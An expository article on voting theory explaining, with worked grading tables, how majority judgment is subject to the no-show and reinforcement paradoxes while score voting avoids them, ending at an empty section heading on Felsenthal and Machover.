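# The No-Show and Reinforcement Paradoxes in Voting Methods with Rated Ballots

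## Rated ballots and the rules that count them

The no-show paradox occurs when a voter gets a winner they like less by casting a sincere ballot than by not voting. The reinforcement paradox occurs when a candidate wins in each of two separate electorates but loses when all the ballots are counted together.

Both ideas come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' opinions into one decision. Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, credits Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams with the first description of the no-show paradox. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, credit Peyton Young with the condition that the reinforcement paradox violates. The field grew up around ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates in order. On a rated ballot, the voter instead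 gives each candidate a grade from a fixed ordered scale, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10 or a series of words from Excellent down to Poor. Whether the paradoxes can occur on rated ballots depends on the counting rule. Adding up numerical grades avoids both. Majority judgment, the median-based rule that the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised, is open to both. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki include freedom from the no-show paradox in a list of nine desirable properties and concede that their method lacks it.

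### The grading table

Every rule discussed here starts from a table with a row for each candidate, a column for each voter and a grade in each cell. In 2015 a jury of six at LAMSADE, a research laboratory of Université Paris-Dauphine, graded six students who wanted doctoral fellowships. The scale had five grades: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Passable and Insufficient. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, give the jury's table:

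| Student | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 | Juror 4 | Juror 5 | Juror 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Excellent | Very Good | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent |
| B | Excellent | Very Good | Very Good | Very Good | Good | Very Good |
| C | Passable | Excellent | Good | Very Good | Very Good | Excellent |
| D | Very Good | Good | Passable | Good | Good | Good |
| E | Good | Passable | Very Good | Good | Good | Good |
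| F | Very Good | Passable | Insufficient | Passable | Passable | Good |

A column shows one voter's preferences. Juror 1 prefers A and B to D and F, prefers D and F to E, and puts C last. Equal grades express no preference, either because the voter is indifferent or because the difference is too small for the scale to show. With six students and only five grades, every juror had to grade at least two students alike. Ties are also common on longer scales and in larger electorates. In an experiment at Orsay during the French presidential election of 2007, 23.3% of voters gave the same grade to François Bayrou and Ségolène Royal, two of the three main candidates. Such voters are easy to handle when studying the no-show paradox, because a voter is no worse off if the win passes between two candidates they graded equally.

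De Swart explains in *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair* that one can infer a voter's preferences from their grades, but not the reverse. One voter may find A excellent and B bad, while another finds A bad and B even worse, but both prefer A to B.

A row gives a candidate's list of grades, which it is convenient to sort from best to worst. Student C's list is Excellent, Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Good, Passable. Sorting discards the information about which voter gave which grade, and this can hide a majority. In an example of de Swart's, five voters grade two candidates:

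| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | good | acceptable | poor | excellent | very good |
| Second candidate | very good | good | acceptable | poor | reject |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 each grade the second candidate one step higher than the first, so the second candidate wins a simple majority vote by three to two. But when each candidate's grades are sorted from best to worst, the first candidate's run from excellent to poor and the second's from very good to reject. The first candidate is one step ahead at every position, and so wins under both score voting and majority judgment.

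### Score voting and approval voting

Score voting, also called range voting, elects the candidate with the highest total of numerical grades. If every voter grades every candidate, the total and the mean rank the candidates the same way.

If the ballot uses words, a point-summing method assigns each grade a fixed number of points and elects the candidate with the highest total. The choice of points can determine the winner. Suppose the five grades of the fellowship jury are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Student B then beats student C by 18 to 17. If Excellent is worth 6 points instead of 4, the same grades make C beat B by 21 to 20.

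Approval voting is score voting with two grades, 0 and 1. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Balinski and Laraki calculate that if the jurors had approved every student they graded Good or better, A and B would have tied with six approvals each, while C, D and E would have had five each and F two. The five-grade ballots easily separate A from B, since A has five Excellents and B has one.

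### Majority judgment

Majority judgment begins with the median of each candidate's grades, called the majority-grade. When the *n* grades are sorted from best to worst and *n* is odd, the majority-grade is the one in position (*n* + 1)/2. If *n* is even, it is the lower of the two middle grades, in position (*n* + 2)/2. In the five-voter example, the majority-grade is the third grade, which is "good" for the first candidate and "acceptable" for the second. With six jurors it is the fourth, so student C's majority-grade is "Very Good".

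When the number of voters is even, Balinski and Laraki use the lower of the two middle grades because they want a rule that rewards agreement. In their example, two judges give one competitor 10.9 and 9.8, and another 10.5 and 10.2. The upper middle favours the first competitor, while the lower middle favours the second, on whom the judges agree more closely. Francis Galton, the statistician who recommended the median for jury decisions in 1907, would have averaged the two middle values, which gives both competitors 10.35. The lower middle also guarantees that more than half of the voters gave the candidate at least the majority-grade, whereas with the upper middle it might be exactly half.

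The candidate with the highest majority-grade wins. On a short scale several candidates will often share it, and majority judgment then applies its own tie-break:

1. Remove one copy of the shared majority-grade from each tied candidate's list.
2. Find the majority-grade of the grades that remain.
3. If the candidates still tie, repeat.

Students B and C both have the majority-grade Very Good. B has one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good. Removing one Very Good from each student leaves five grades, with Very Good third on both lists. Removing another leaves B with Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Good and C with Excellent, Excellent, Good, Passable. The majority-grade is again the third on the list, which is Very Good for B and Good for C. So B ranks above C, and C's extra Excellent does not affect the result.

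The procedure ties two candidates only if their lists are identical, as with students D and E. Balinski and Laraki later described the same ranking in another way. Their description compares the two candidates' middle grades, then the pair of grades just outside the middle, and so on outwards until the pairs differ. A candidate ranks higher if their pair is at least as high at both ends and higher at one, or if their pair lies strictly inside the other candidate's. Just outside the middle, B has Very Good and Very Good, and C has Excellent and Good, so B again ranks higher.

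With thousands of ballots nobody needs to strike out grades one at a time. Let *p* be the share of a candidate's grades above the majority-grade and *q* the share below it. Two candidates with the same majority-grade have four such shares between them, and the largest of the four decides. If it is a *p*, the candidate it belongs to ranks ahead. If it is a *q*, that candidate ranks behind. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, gives figures from a poll of 737 ballots taken shortly before the first round of the French presidential election of 2012, among them these:

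| Candidate | Share above (*p*) | Majority-grade | Share below (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 45.05% | Good | 43.28% |
| François Bayrou | 34.06% | Good | 40.71% |
| Philippe Poutou | 26.19% | Poor | 45.73% |
| Marine Le Pen | 46.13% | Poor | 47.63% |

Between Hollande and Bayrou, the largest share is the 45.05% who graded Hollande above Good, so Hollande ranks ahead of Bayrou. Between Poutou and Le Pen, the largest share is the 47.63% who graded Le Pen below Poor, so Le Pen ranks behind Poutou despite having far more grades above Poor than Poutou.

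The shortcut agrees with the longer procedure because striking out medians removes grades from the middle of a sorted list outwards, at the same pace on both sides. Hollande's Goods extend from the middle across 4.95% of the ballots on the upper side (50 minus 45.05) and 6.72% on the lower side. Bayrou's extend across 15.94% above and about 9.3% below. Hollande's upper Goods are therefore used up first, and the first difference to appear is a grade better than Good for Hollande. The largest share always marks the side on which the median grades run out soonest. If two shares are exactly equal, the full tie-break is still needed, but Balinski and Laraki report that with about 20 voters or more and about six grades, the shortcut had been enough in every use up to then. Other highest-median rules combine *p* and *q* in different ways.

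### When the mean and the median disagree

Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues (2021), in *Deepest Voting*, have nine voters grade two candidates on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Here are the two lists, sorted:

| | Grades from best to worst | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.95, 0.84, 0.69, 0.61, 0.45, 0.43, 0.38, 0.34, 0.14 | 4.83 | 0.537 | 0.45 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.68, 0.66, 0.64, 0.48, 0.43, 0.16, 0.14 | 4.74 | 0.527 | 0.64 |

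Score voting elects candidate 1, and majority judgment elects candidate 2. Candidate 1 has the two highest grades in the table, which raise its mean. Candidate 2's median falls at the edge of a cluster of grades between 0.64 and 0.80. If the voter who gave candidate 1 a grade of 0.95 had given 0.85 instead, candidate 1's total would have dropped to 4.73 and score voting would have elected candidate 2. Candidate 1's median would have stayed at 0.45, as it would for any grade of 0.45 or higher from that voter. If every grade above 0.5 counts as an approval, approval voting elects candidate 2 by five approvals to four.

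Real judges produce such splits too. At the 2001 Four Continents Figure Skating Championships, nine judges' marks for the men's short program gave Michael Weiss an average of 10.73 and Takeshi Honda 10.72. Both skaters had a majority-grade of 10.8. When Balinski and Laraki removed one 10.8 from each skater's marks, the next majority-grade was 10.7 for Honda and 10.6 for Weiss, which put Honda ahead, the reverse of the order by average.

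Balinski and Laraki preferred verbal grades because voters can share an understanding of a word like "Good", while adding numbers assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same, which is rarely true of grades. They preferred the median because it needs only the order of the grades, and because a voter who has already graded a candidate above the median cannot raise that median by exaggerating.

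### Two properties the three rules share

Score voting, approval voting and majority judgment all satisfy independence of other candidates, which means that the order of two candidates depends only on the grades those two receive. If a third candidate withdraws and voters keep their other grades the same, the order of the other two does not change. Voters might change their grades, however. Balinski and Laraki point out that under approval voting, a voter whose favourite withdraws may decide to approve someone else.

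Suppose a rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and its rankings are transitive (if A is at least level with B, and B with C, then A is at least level with C). Balinski and Laraki state that such a rule satisfies independence exactly when it ranks candidates by their lists of grades alone, regardless of who gave which grade. The argument that independence requires this starts with two candidates whose rows are identical except that one gets Good from the first voter and Poor from the second, and the other gets Poor from the first and Good from the second. Exchanging the names of the two voters swaps the rows, so a rule that treats voters and candidates alike must declare a tie. Any reshuffling of a row is a series of such swaps. Independence allows the intermediate rows to be added as extra candidates without changing how the original pair is ranked, and transitivity then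 implies that the first and last rows in the series tie.

Independence also makes the paradoxes easier to study. If an extra ballot changes the winner from A to B, it has changed the order of A and B. The grades of those two candidates are enough to show this, so a counterexample needs only two rows.

The other shared property is faithfulness, which means that with a single voter, the rule orders the candidates as that voter's grades do. The idea goes back to a 1974 paper by Young on ranked ballots. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) defines it in that setting as the requirement that the social ranking match the lone voter's. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* has a version that allows ties, which suits rated ballots because equal grades should produce a tie. All three rules are faithful, since a single voter's grade for a candidate is also the total, the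 mean and the median, and under approval voting the lone voter's approved candidates tie for first place.

Faithfulness is worth stating, though it may seem weak, because without it a rule that declares every candidate tied, whatever the ballots, would count as free of both paradoxes. Under that rule, no voter could get a worse result by voting, and no candidate who won in two separate electorates could lose when they were combined.

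## The no-show paradox on graded ballots

Participation compares two elections that differ by one ballot. Take any grading table and find the winner, then add a column for one more voter and find the winner again. Write *g*(X) for the grade that the extra voter gives candidate X. A rule satisfies participation if, for every table and every extra column,

*g*(winner with the extra ballot) ≥ *g*(winner without it).

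In a no-show paradox the inequality fails, because adding a voter who graded A above B changes the winner from A to B. Only the order of the voter's grades matters, so a difference of one grade is enough. The definition also assumes a sincere ballot, on which the voter grades A above B only if they prefer A. Ties for first place would need a further convention, but none occur in the examples below.

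Fishburn and Brams described the paradox for ranked ballots in 1983. Others, including Brandt, Dong and Peters in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024), credit it to a 1988 article by the economist Hervé Moulin. Moulin proved that with four or more candidates, the paradox can occur under every rule that always elects a candidate who beats each rival in a head-to-head majority vote. The theorem does not cover majority judgment, which sometimes fails to elect such a candidate. Median rules are also subject to the paradox, but for a different reason.

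### Stronger and weaker versions

A rule that protects every single voter from the no-show paradox also protects every group of voters who cast identical ballots. Suppose such a group joins and changes the winner from A to B, whom they all grade lower. If the members join one at a time, the winner's grade on their common ballot must drop at some step, and the member who joins at that step suffers the paradox alone. An example with two such joiners is therefore enough to show that a rule fails to protect single voters.

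A weaker requirement, positive involvement, covers only voters who grade the current winner above everyone else. If A is winning and such a voter joins, A should still win. A rule could in principle meet this requirement and still fail participation, by harming only voters whose favourite was already losing. For rules that satisfy independence of other candidates, however, the two requirements are equivalent. Suppose a new ballot changes the winner from A to B, and the voter grades A above B but some third candidate higher still. If the table is reduced to the rows of A and B, the ballot still changes the winner from A to B, and A is now the voter's favourite, so positive involvement fails too. A narrower reading of positive involvement covers only voters who give A the top grade on the scale, and a rule that fails participation does not necessarily violate that version.

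Separability requires that ballots grading A and B equally leave the order of A and B unchanged. Jean-François Laslier discusses the condition at length in *The strange “Majority Judgment”* (2018), a critique of majority judgment. Separability and participation are independent. A rule that elects the candidate with the lowest total satisfies separability, since equal grades add equally to both totals, but it fails participation. A rule that elects the candidate whose worst grade is highest satisfies participation but fails separability. A new ballot that grades the leader above the other candidate keeps the leader ahead, but one that gives both the bottom grade turns the lead into a tie.

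### The two late diners

Laslier adapts an example that Zahid published in 2009. Eleven friends are choosing between restaurants A and B by majority judgment, on a scale of seven grades. Two are late, so the other nine vote without them and choose A. Both latecomers prefer A, grading it Excellent and B Very good, but adding their ballots makes B the winner.

| | Excellent | Very good | Good | Quite good | Acceptable | Mediocre | To be rejected | Median |
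|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nine diners | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Quite good |
| B, nine diners | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Acceptable |
| A, eleven diners | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Quite good |
| B, eleven diners | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Good |

With nine diners the median is the fifth grade from the top, and with eleven it is the sixth. A's median stays at Quite good, while B's rises two steps, from Acceptable to Good. If the two latecomers had stayed at home, the group would have gone to A, the restaurant the latecomers prefer.

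The example violates positive involvement on both readings, since A is the latecomers' favourite and they give A the top grade on the scale. It applies to every highest-median rule, because the medians differ in both counts, so no tie-break is needed, and both counts have an odd number of voters, so there is only one middle grade.

After the first latecomer votes, each list has ten grades. The lower middle grade is the sixth, which is Quite good for A and Acceptable for B, so A still wins. The result changes only when the second latecomer votes. A rule that used the upper middle grade would have switched to B after the first latecomer's vote.

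Under score voting, the late ballots widen A's lead, as one would expect. Grades are worth from 6 points for Excellent down to 0 for To be rejected. The nine diners give A 31 points and B 23. The latecomers add 12 to A and 10 to B, so A's lead grows from 8 points to 10. A candidate can overtake the leader in total points only if the new voters give that candidate more points than the leader.

Laslier adds a twist. Suppose the latecomers send word that they like both restaurants equally and will go along with either. They still decide the result:

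| | Excellent | Very good | Good | Quite good | Acceptable | Mediocre | To be rejected | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if both find both Excellent | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Quite good |
| B, if both find both Excellent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Good |
| A, if both find both Acceptable | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Quite good |
| B, if both find both Acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Acceptable |

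If they give both restaurants the same grade, and it is Good or better, such as Excellent, the group must go to B. If they grade both Quite good, the medians are equal and majority judgment's tie-break favours A. If they give both the same lower grade, such as Acceptable, A wins without a tie-break.

### Why the winner changes

The nine diners' grades, sorted from best to worst, show where the trouble comes from:

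| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Very good | Very good | Quite good | Quite good | Quite good | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B | Very good | Very good | Good | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable | Mediocre | To be rejected | To be rejected |

With only these nine, the rule compares the two lists at place 5. With two extra grades at the top of each list, the middle grade is the sixth of eleven, which was the fourth of the original nine. The rule therefore compares the lists at place 4, the only place in the table where B is ahead. In *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, his reply to Laslier, Balinski (2018) also attributes the switch to this one-place shift, and says B gains because its grades happen to jump at exactly that place.

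The latecomers determine which way the medians move, but how far each one moves depends on the next grade up in that candidate's own list. A's next grade was another Quite good, so A's median stayed the same. B's was a Good, so B's median skipped a whole grade. The latecomers' preference for A had no effect, because Excellent and Very good both count only as grades above the median.

If four or more latecomers with the same opinion had come, A would have won again. With four, the comparison moves to place 3, where A has a Very good and B a Good. One such latecomer leaves A the winner, while two or three make B win. A friend who persuaded two others to come along could therefore cause a worse result for all three, but persuading three others would not have done so.

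Suppose A's median is higher than B's, and a newcomer grades A above B. A new grade can pull a candidate's median towards itself but never past itself. The newcomer can therefore raise B's median above A's only by grading both candidates above A's old median, and can lower A's median below B's only by grading both below B's old median. In the restaurant example, A's median was Quite good and the latecomers graded B Very good and A higher, so they met the first condition. Balinski points out that A would have won if they had graded A Good or better and B Acceptable or worse.

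The two lists must also cross. One candidate's grades dominate another's if, at every place in the sorted lists, the first candidate's grade is at least as high and somewhere it is higher. Equivalently, the first candidate has at least as many grades at or above each grade on the scale, and more for some grade. A ballot that prefers the first candidate, or grades both alike, cannot end this dominance, because whenever it adds to the second candidate's count at or above some grade, it also adds to the first's. Majority judgment always ranks a dominating candidate ahead, so such a ballot cannot put the other candidate in front. Balinski reports that dominance is common and gives an example from the French poll of 2012, in which 45.05% of voters gave François Hollande one of the top three grades, against 38.26% for Nicolas Sarkozy. Hollande also led at the other cut-offs on the scale, so no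 number of extra ballots from people who preferred him could have put Sarkozy ahead.

### The same effect with low grades

Low grades push the middle down instead of up, and the winner suffers if its grades drop sharply just below the median. Laslier borrows a second example from Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting, to show that a minor candidate can spoil an election under majority judgment. It is loosely based on the American presidential election of 2000, with grades from 0 to 20:

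| Number of voters | Al Gore | Ralph Nader | George W. Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

With 100 voters, a candidate's majority-grade is the 51st grade from the top. Gore gets 4, Nader 6 and Bush 0, so Nader wins even though only three voters support him warmly. Laslier attributes this result to Gore's supporters grading Nader slightly higher than Nader's supporters grade Gore.

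The table also contains a no-show paradox. If three of Bush's 48 supporters stay home, the median is the 49th of 97 grades. This is 6 for Nader, 0 for Bush and 20 for Gore, so Gore wins. But that 20 is the last on Gore's list. If the three vote, their low grades for Gore and Nader move the median down two places, which lowers Gore's median to 4 and leaves Nader's at 6. Nader then wins. Bush's supporters grade Gore 2 and Nader 0, so the three get a worse result by voting than by staying home.

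The full table does not violate positive involvement, because Gore is not the three voters' favourite. Without Bush, Gore becomes the candidate they grade highest, so the remaining two rows, for Gore and Nader, do violate it.

Balinski dismisses Smith's table as fiction, arguing that real electorates never split into three such uniform blocks and that many Bush voters would rate Gore well above 2. This objection concerns how often such a table would occur and does not change the result majority judgment gives for it.

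### Whether it is a fault

Felsenthal and Machover critically evaluated majority judgment in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure* (2008), a year after Balinski and Laraki's 2007 article on the method. Laslier lists them among several authors who have classified the paradoxes of median rules.

Laslier argues that the restaurant example shows extra support for a winner can make the winner lose. He grants that this cannot happen while the electorate stays the same. If an existing voter raises A's grade, A's median rises or stays the same, and no other candidate's median changes. A new ballot differs because it adds a grade to every candidate's list. Laslier's broader complaint is that choosing the best median means picking the half of the population that is easiest to please and disregarding the rest. He also cites results from welfare economics on separability. With three or more alternatives,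 a separable rule must add up numerical values or, at the extreme, judge each alternative by the person it leaves worst off, and a rule based on medians does neither.

Balinski, in a reply that Laraki endorsed in full, denies that the median disregards anyone, because it is the middle grade and moves whenever a voter arrives or leaves. That is a fair answer to the charge of neglect, but the same movement produces the no-show paradox. The late diners' ballots did count, but they helped elect the restaurant those diners liked less.

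Balinski then argues that the restaurant result is no paradox for the eleven friends as a group. They agreed to follow the majority's grades, and those grades changed when two new opinions came in. But he accepts that, in a contest between A and B, the two latecomers might well conclude that they should have stayed away. Participation concerns the latecomers' point of view, and a member whom the procedure penalised for voting still has a complaint even if the group followed the procedure it agreed to.

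He next argues that the latecomers had little at stake, since Excellent and Very good are neighbouring grades and A would still have won if they had graded the two restaurants markedly differently. That is correct in the restaurant example, but only because the two grades would then have been on opposite sides of the medians. Grades can be far apart and still be on the same side. Suppose nine diners grade restaurant C Mediocre, while four of them grade restaurant D Acceptable and five grade it To be rejected. C wins, with a median of Mediocre against To be rejected. Two latecomers now grade C Excellent and D only Acceptable, four steps lower. C's median is still Mediocre, because nine of its eleven grades are. D now has six Acceptables out of eleven, so its median rises to Acceptable and it wins.

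Voters can also give two candidates similar grades and still care a great deal which of them wins. Another passage in Balinski's reply illustrates this, where he argues that grades measure the merit of candidates, not the satisfaction voters would get from the result. In 2002, left-wing voters in France might have graded Jacques Chirac Passable or Insufficient and Jean-Marie Le Pen To be rejected, yet strongly wanted Chirac to beat Le Pen. Both grades are low and only a step or two apart. If both lie below the medians, these voters are exposed to the low-grade form of the paradox, and they would be unlikely to agree that they had little at stake.

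Aubin and colleagues defend the low-grade form on principle. In their example three voters grade two candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a very small positive number:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | ε |
| Voter 3 | 0 | ε |

With only the first two voters, a rule that averages the two middle grades gives candidate 1 a score of 0.5 and candidate 2 slightly more, so candidate 2 wins. Voter 3 prefers candidate 2, but once voter 3 joins, the medians are 0.5 and ε, and candidate 1 wins. Majority judgment itself uses the lower middle grade, so it elects candidate 1 both times and avoids the paradox in this example. Aubin and colleagues find the outcome acceptable because voter 3 barely distinguishes between the candidates and, with a grade of only ε for candidate 2, supports neither.

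Their argument fits Bush's supporters in Smith's table, who did not back Gore, but it is harder to apply to the late diners, who gave A the highest grade available. Even for low grades, it addresses only half of the complaint, because voter 3's ballot doesn't support candidate 2 but grades candidate 1 even lower, and candidate 1 gains from it.

Much of the disagreement is about separability. Balinski considers it a bad property because a person who finds two candidates Excellent has a different opinion from a person who finds both Insufficient, and he thinks the result should reflect that difference. He has a point if the purpose is to measure merit, because two more Excellents are evidence that B is a better restaurant than the first nine grades suggested, and B's median rises. But the same ballots are equally good evidence about A. If the only choice left is between A and B, a ballot that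 gives both the same grade is no reason to switch from one to the other. The rule switches because the added ballot changes the place at which it compares the other diners' grades.

In his last defence, Balinski argues that the only way to keep independence of other candidates and rule out the no-show paradox is to add up points. He objects to adding grades, and voters can easily manipulate a total. He accepts that the paradox is a defect, but he believes it practically never happens and thinks preventing it does not justify adding points.

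### The "no-show syndrome" of approval voting

Balinski and Laraki have also made a similar charge against approval voting. In *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* (2022), they prove that majority judgment with three grades is free of the no-show paradox and accept that approval voting is too. But they accuse approval voting of a closely related "no-show syndrome" and of "insensitivity", neither of which is a standard term in the field. An example in Balinski's reply to Laslier probably shows what they mean.

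Suppose the nine diners use approval voting and approve every restaurant they find Good or better. B then wins by four approvals to three. Ten more diners arrive, and all of them find A Excellent and B Very good. They approve both restaurants, so B still wins, by 14 to 13, and would still win if a thousand more diners like them voted. Majority judgment would choose A, because its median grade is Excellent and B's is Very good.

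On this reading the syndrome is not a failure of participation, because B wins with or without the ten diners. Their ballots have no effect, which is a less serious problem than ballots that backfire. Approval voting never harms a voter who approves every candidate above some cut-off of their own. If such a ballot changes the winner from A to B, it must have added an approval to B and none to A, so the voter prefers B. The ten diners could have elected A by approving A alone, which would have given A 13 approvals to B's four. Similarly, the two late diners under majority judgment could have kept A as the winner by grading B Acceptable.

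The example does show that two grades can be too few, because the ten diners had an opinion that their ballots could not express. The problem comes from the shortage of grades, not from adding them up. Balinski notes that one can read approval voting as majority judgment with two grades, Approve and Disapprove, and on such a ballot majority judgment would also ignore the ten diners. Score voting on the original seven-grade scale would count their opinion, putting A ahead by 31 points to 23 among the first nine diners and by 91 to 73 once the ten have voted. A longer scale therefore cures the syndrome without introducing the no-show paradox, provided that the rule adds the grades instead of taking their median.

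## The reinforcement paradox on graded ballots

If the two late diners had voted separately under majority judgment, they would have chosen restaurant A, as the other nine did, yet all eleven together chose B. This example also shows the reinforcement paradox, which can occur even between districts of equal size.

### The definition, with ties

Let *W*(*E*) be the set of winners in an electorate *E*. The set has more than one member if candidates tie for first place. Take a second electorate *F* with the same candidates and no voter in common with *E*, and write *E* + *F* for the electorate that contains all the ballots. A rule satisfies reinforcement if, whenever at least one candidate wins in both *E* and *F*,

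*W*(*E* + *F*) = *W*(*E*) ∩ *W*(*F*).

The winners of the merged election must be exactly the candidates who won in both parts. If nobody won in both, the property requires nothing.

A candidate who wins outright in both electorates must therefore win outright in the merged one. If A wins outright in *E* and ties with B in *F*, A must win alone in the merged electorate, because the voters in *E* break the tie. If A and B are the joint winners in both, they must be the joint winners overall. Felsenthal (2010), who compiled examples of paradoxes under many voting rules, applies the same strict standard, counting it as a paradox when a candidate wins two districts but only ties for first place after they merge.

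A weaker version of reinforcement requires only that any candidate who wins in both electorates also win in the merged one, possibly tied with others. The rule that elects the candidate whose worst grade is highest satisfies this version but not the full one. For example, if A beats B in one district and both have a worst grade of 0 in the other, they tie in the merged election, although only A won in both districts. Majority judgment fails even the weaker version.

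### Agreement on winners, rankings and final grades

Two electorates can agree on more than the winner, or on something else entirely, and each kind of agreement gives its own version of reinforcement:

- The winner version is the definition above.
- The ranking version requires that if two electorates put all the candidates in the same order, the merged electorate does too.
- The grade version concerns a single candidate. If two electorates give that candidate the same final grade, the merged electorate must give that grade as well.

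On ranked ballots a rule can pass the ranking version and fail the winner version. Kemeny's rule, for example, chooses the order that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Agreements add up across groups of voters, so an order that is best in both groups is also best overall. But in one example with 38 voters, 16 of them produce the order A, B, C, the other 22 produce A, C, B, and all 38 together produce B, A, C. A wins in both groups but loses the merged election. This doesn't violate the ranking version, because the two groups' orders differ on B and C.

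On rated ballots, if a method satisfies independence of other candidates, any example that violates the winner version of reinforcement also gives a violation of the ranking version, apart from ties. If A wins outright in two electorates and B wins after they merge, independence means the same happens when only the ratings of A and B are kept. Both electorates then rank A above B, but the merged electorate ranks B above A.

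Majority judgment passes the grade version if the final grade is the majority-grade. A candidate's majority-grade is the highest grade *g* for which more than half of the voters gave the candidate *g* or better. To prove the result, let *m* be the lower of the candidate's majority-grades in the two districts, and *M* the higher.

1. In each district, more than half of the voters gave the candidate *m* or better. So more than half of all the voters did, and the merged majority-grade is at least *m*.
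2. Take any grade above *M*. In each district, at most half of the voters gave the candidate that grade or better. So at most half of all the voters did, and the merged majority-grade is at most *M*.

The merged majority-grade therefore lies between the two district grades, whatever the districts' sizes, and equals them if the two grades are the same.

### Two districts that agree and a union that does not

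Here five voters in each of two districts grade two candidates from 0 to 3:

| | District 1 | District 2 | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for A | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Grades for B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| A's majority-grade | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B's majority-grade | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Winner | A | A | B |

A wins district 1 by a median grade of 3 to 2 and district 2 by 1 to 0, but B wins the union by 2 to 1. The example shows that every highest-median rule violates reinforcement. No count needs a tie-break, and the two middle grades of each merged list are equal, so it doesn't matter which one a rule uses.

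Both merged grades lie where the proof says they must. A's is between 1 and 3, and B's is between 0 and 2. But A's is at the bottom of its range and B's is at the top. The mean also lies between its two district values, and the proof that Aubin and colleagues give for score voting shows why the same reversal cannot happen there. If the districts have *n*₁ and *n*₂ voters, a candidate's merged mean is

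(*n*₁ × mean in district 1 + *n*₂ × mean in district 2) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

When grades are averaged, each district's mean has the same weight for both candidates, so a candidate who leads in both districts must lead overall. A candidate's overall median also lies between their district medians, but there are no common weights, because its position in that range depends on how that candidate's own grades are distributed.

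The reversal is easier to see from the number of voters who gave each candidate at least a certain grade:

| | A, district 1 | B, district 1 | A, district 2 | B, district 2 | A, both | B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 or better | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 or better | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

When the medians differ, the winner is the candidate who keeps a majority up to the highest cut-off. In district 1 that cut-off is 3, where A has three voters out of five and B has none. In district 2 it is 1, where A has all five and B has two. In the union it is 2, where B has seven voters out of ten and A has three. B was ahead at this cut-off in both districts, by 5 to 3 and by 2 to 0, but both districts were decided at other cut-offs.

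Each column of the table adds up to a candidate's total score. Under score voting, B wins district 1 by 10 to 9, A wins district 2 by 5 to 4, and they tie at 14 when the districts are combined. Because the districts have different winners, this example is not a reinforcement paradox under score voting.

Under majority judgment, A wins both districts, but both candidates have high medians in district 1 and low medians in district 2. Any example that works without a tie-break must have this pattern. For B to overtake A, B's merged median must exceed A's. B's merged median is at most B's higher district median, and A's is at least A's lower one, so B's higher district median must exceed A's lower one. These two medians must come from different districts, because A has the higher median in each district. Both candidates therefore have higher medians in one district than either has in the other.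 The four medians are all different, so four grades is the shortest scale on which this can happen without a tie-break.

The grades need not be as uniform as these. *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, a page on Warren Smith's website, has an example on a scale from 0 to 9:

| | District 1 | District 2 | Medians in districts 1 and 2 | Median in the union |
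|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 7, 4, 0 | 9, 4, 3, 2, 0 | 7 and 3 | 4 |
| B | 9, 8, 6, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 6 and 2 | 5 |

The two candidates' lists are almost the same within each district, and again A wins both districts but loses the union. The example also illustrates the rule for ties under score voting. The candidates tie in district 1 with 28 points each, and A wins district 2 by 18 to 17, so reinforcement requires A to be the sole winner of the union. A wins it by 46 to 45.

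Three grades are enough to produce the paradox if the tie-break decides the merged election. For example, in district 1 A receives the grades 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and B receives five 1s, while in district 2 A receives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and B receives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A wins both districts, with majority-grades of 2 to 1 in the first and 1 to 0 in the second. In the merged election, both candidates have a majority-grade of 1, so the tie-break compares the shares of voters who graded each candidate above or below 1. The largest is the 40% who graded A below 1, so A ranks behind B.

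### Felsenthal and Machover's three regions

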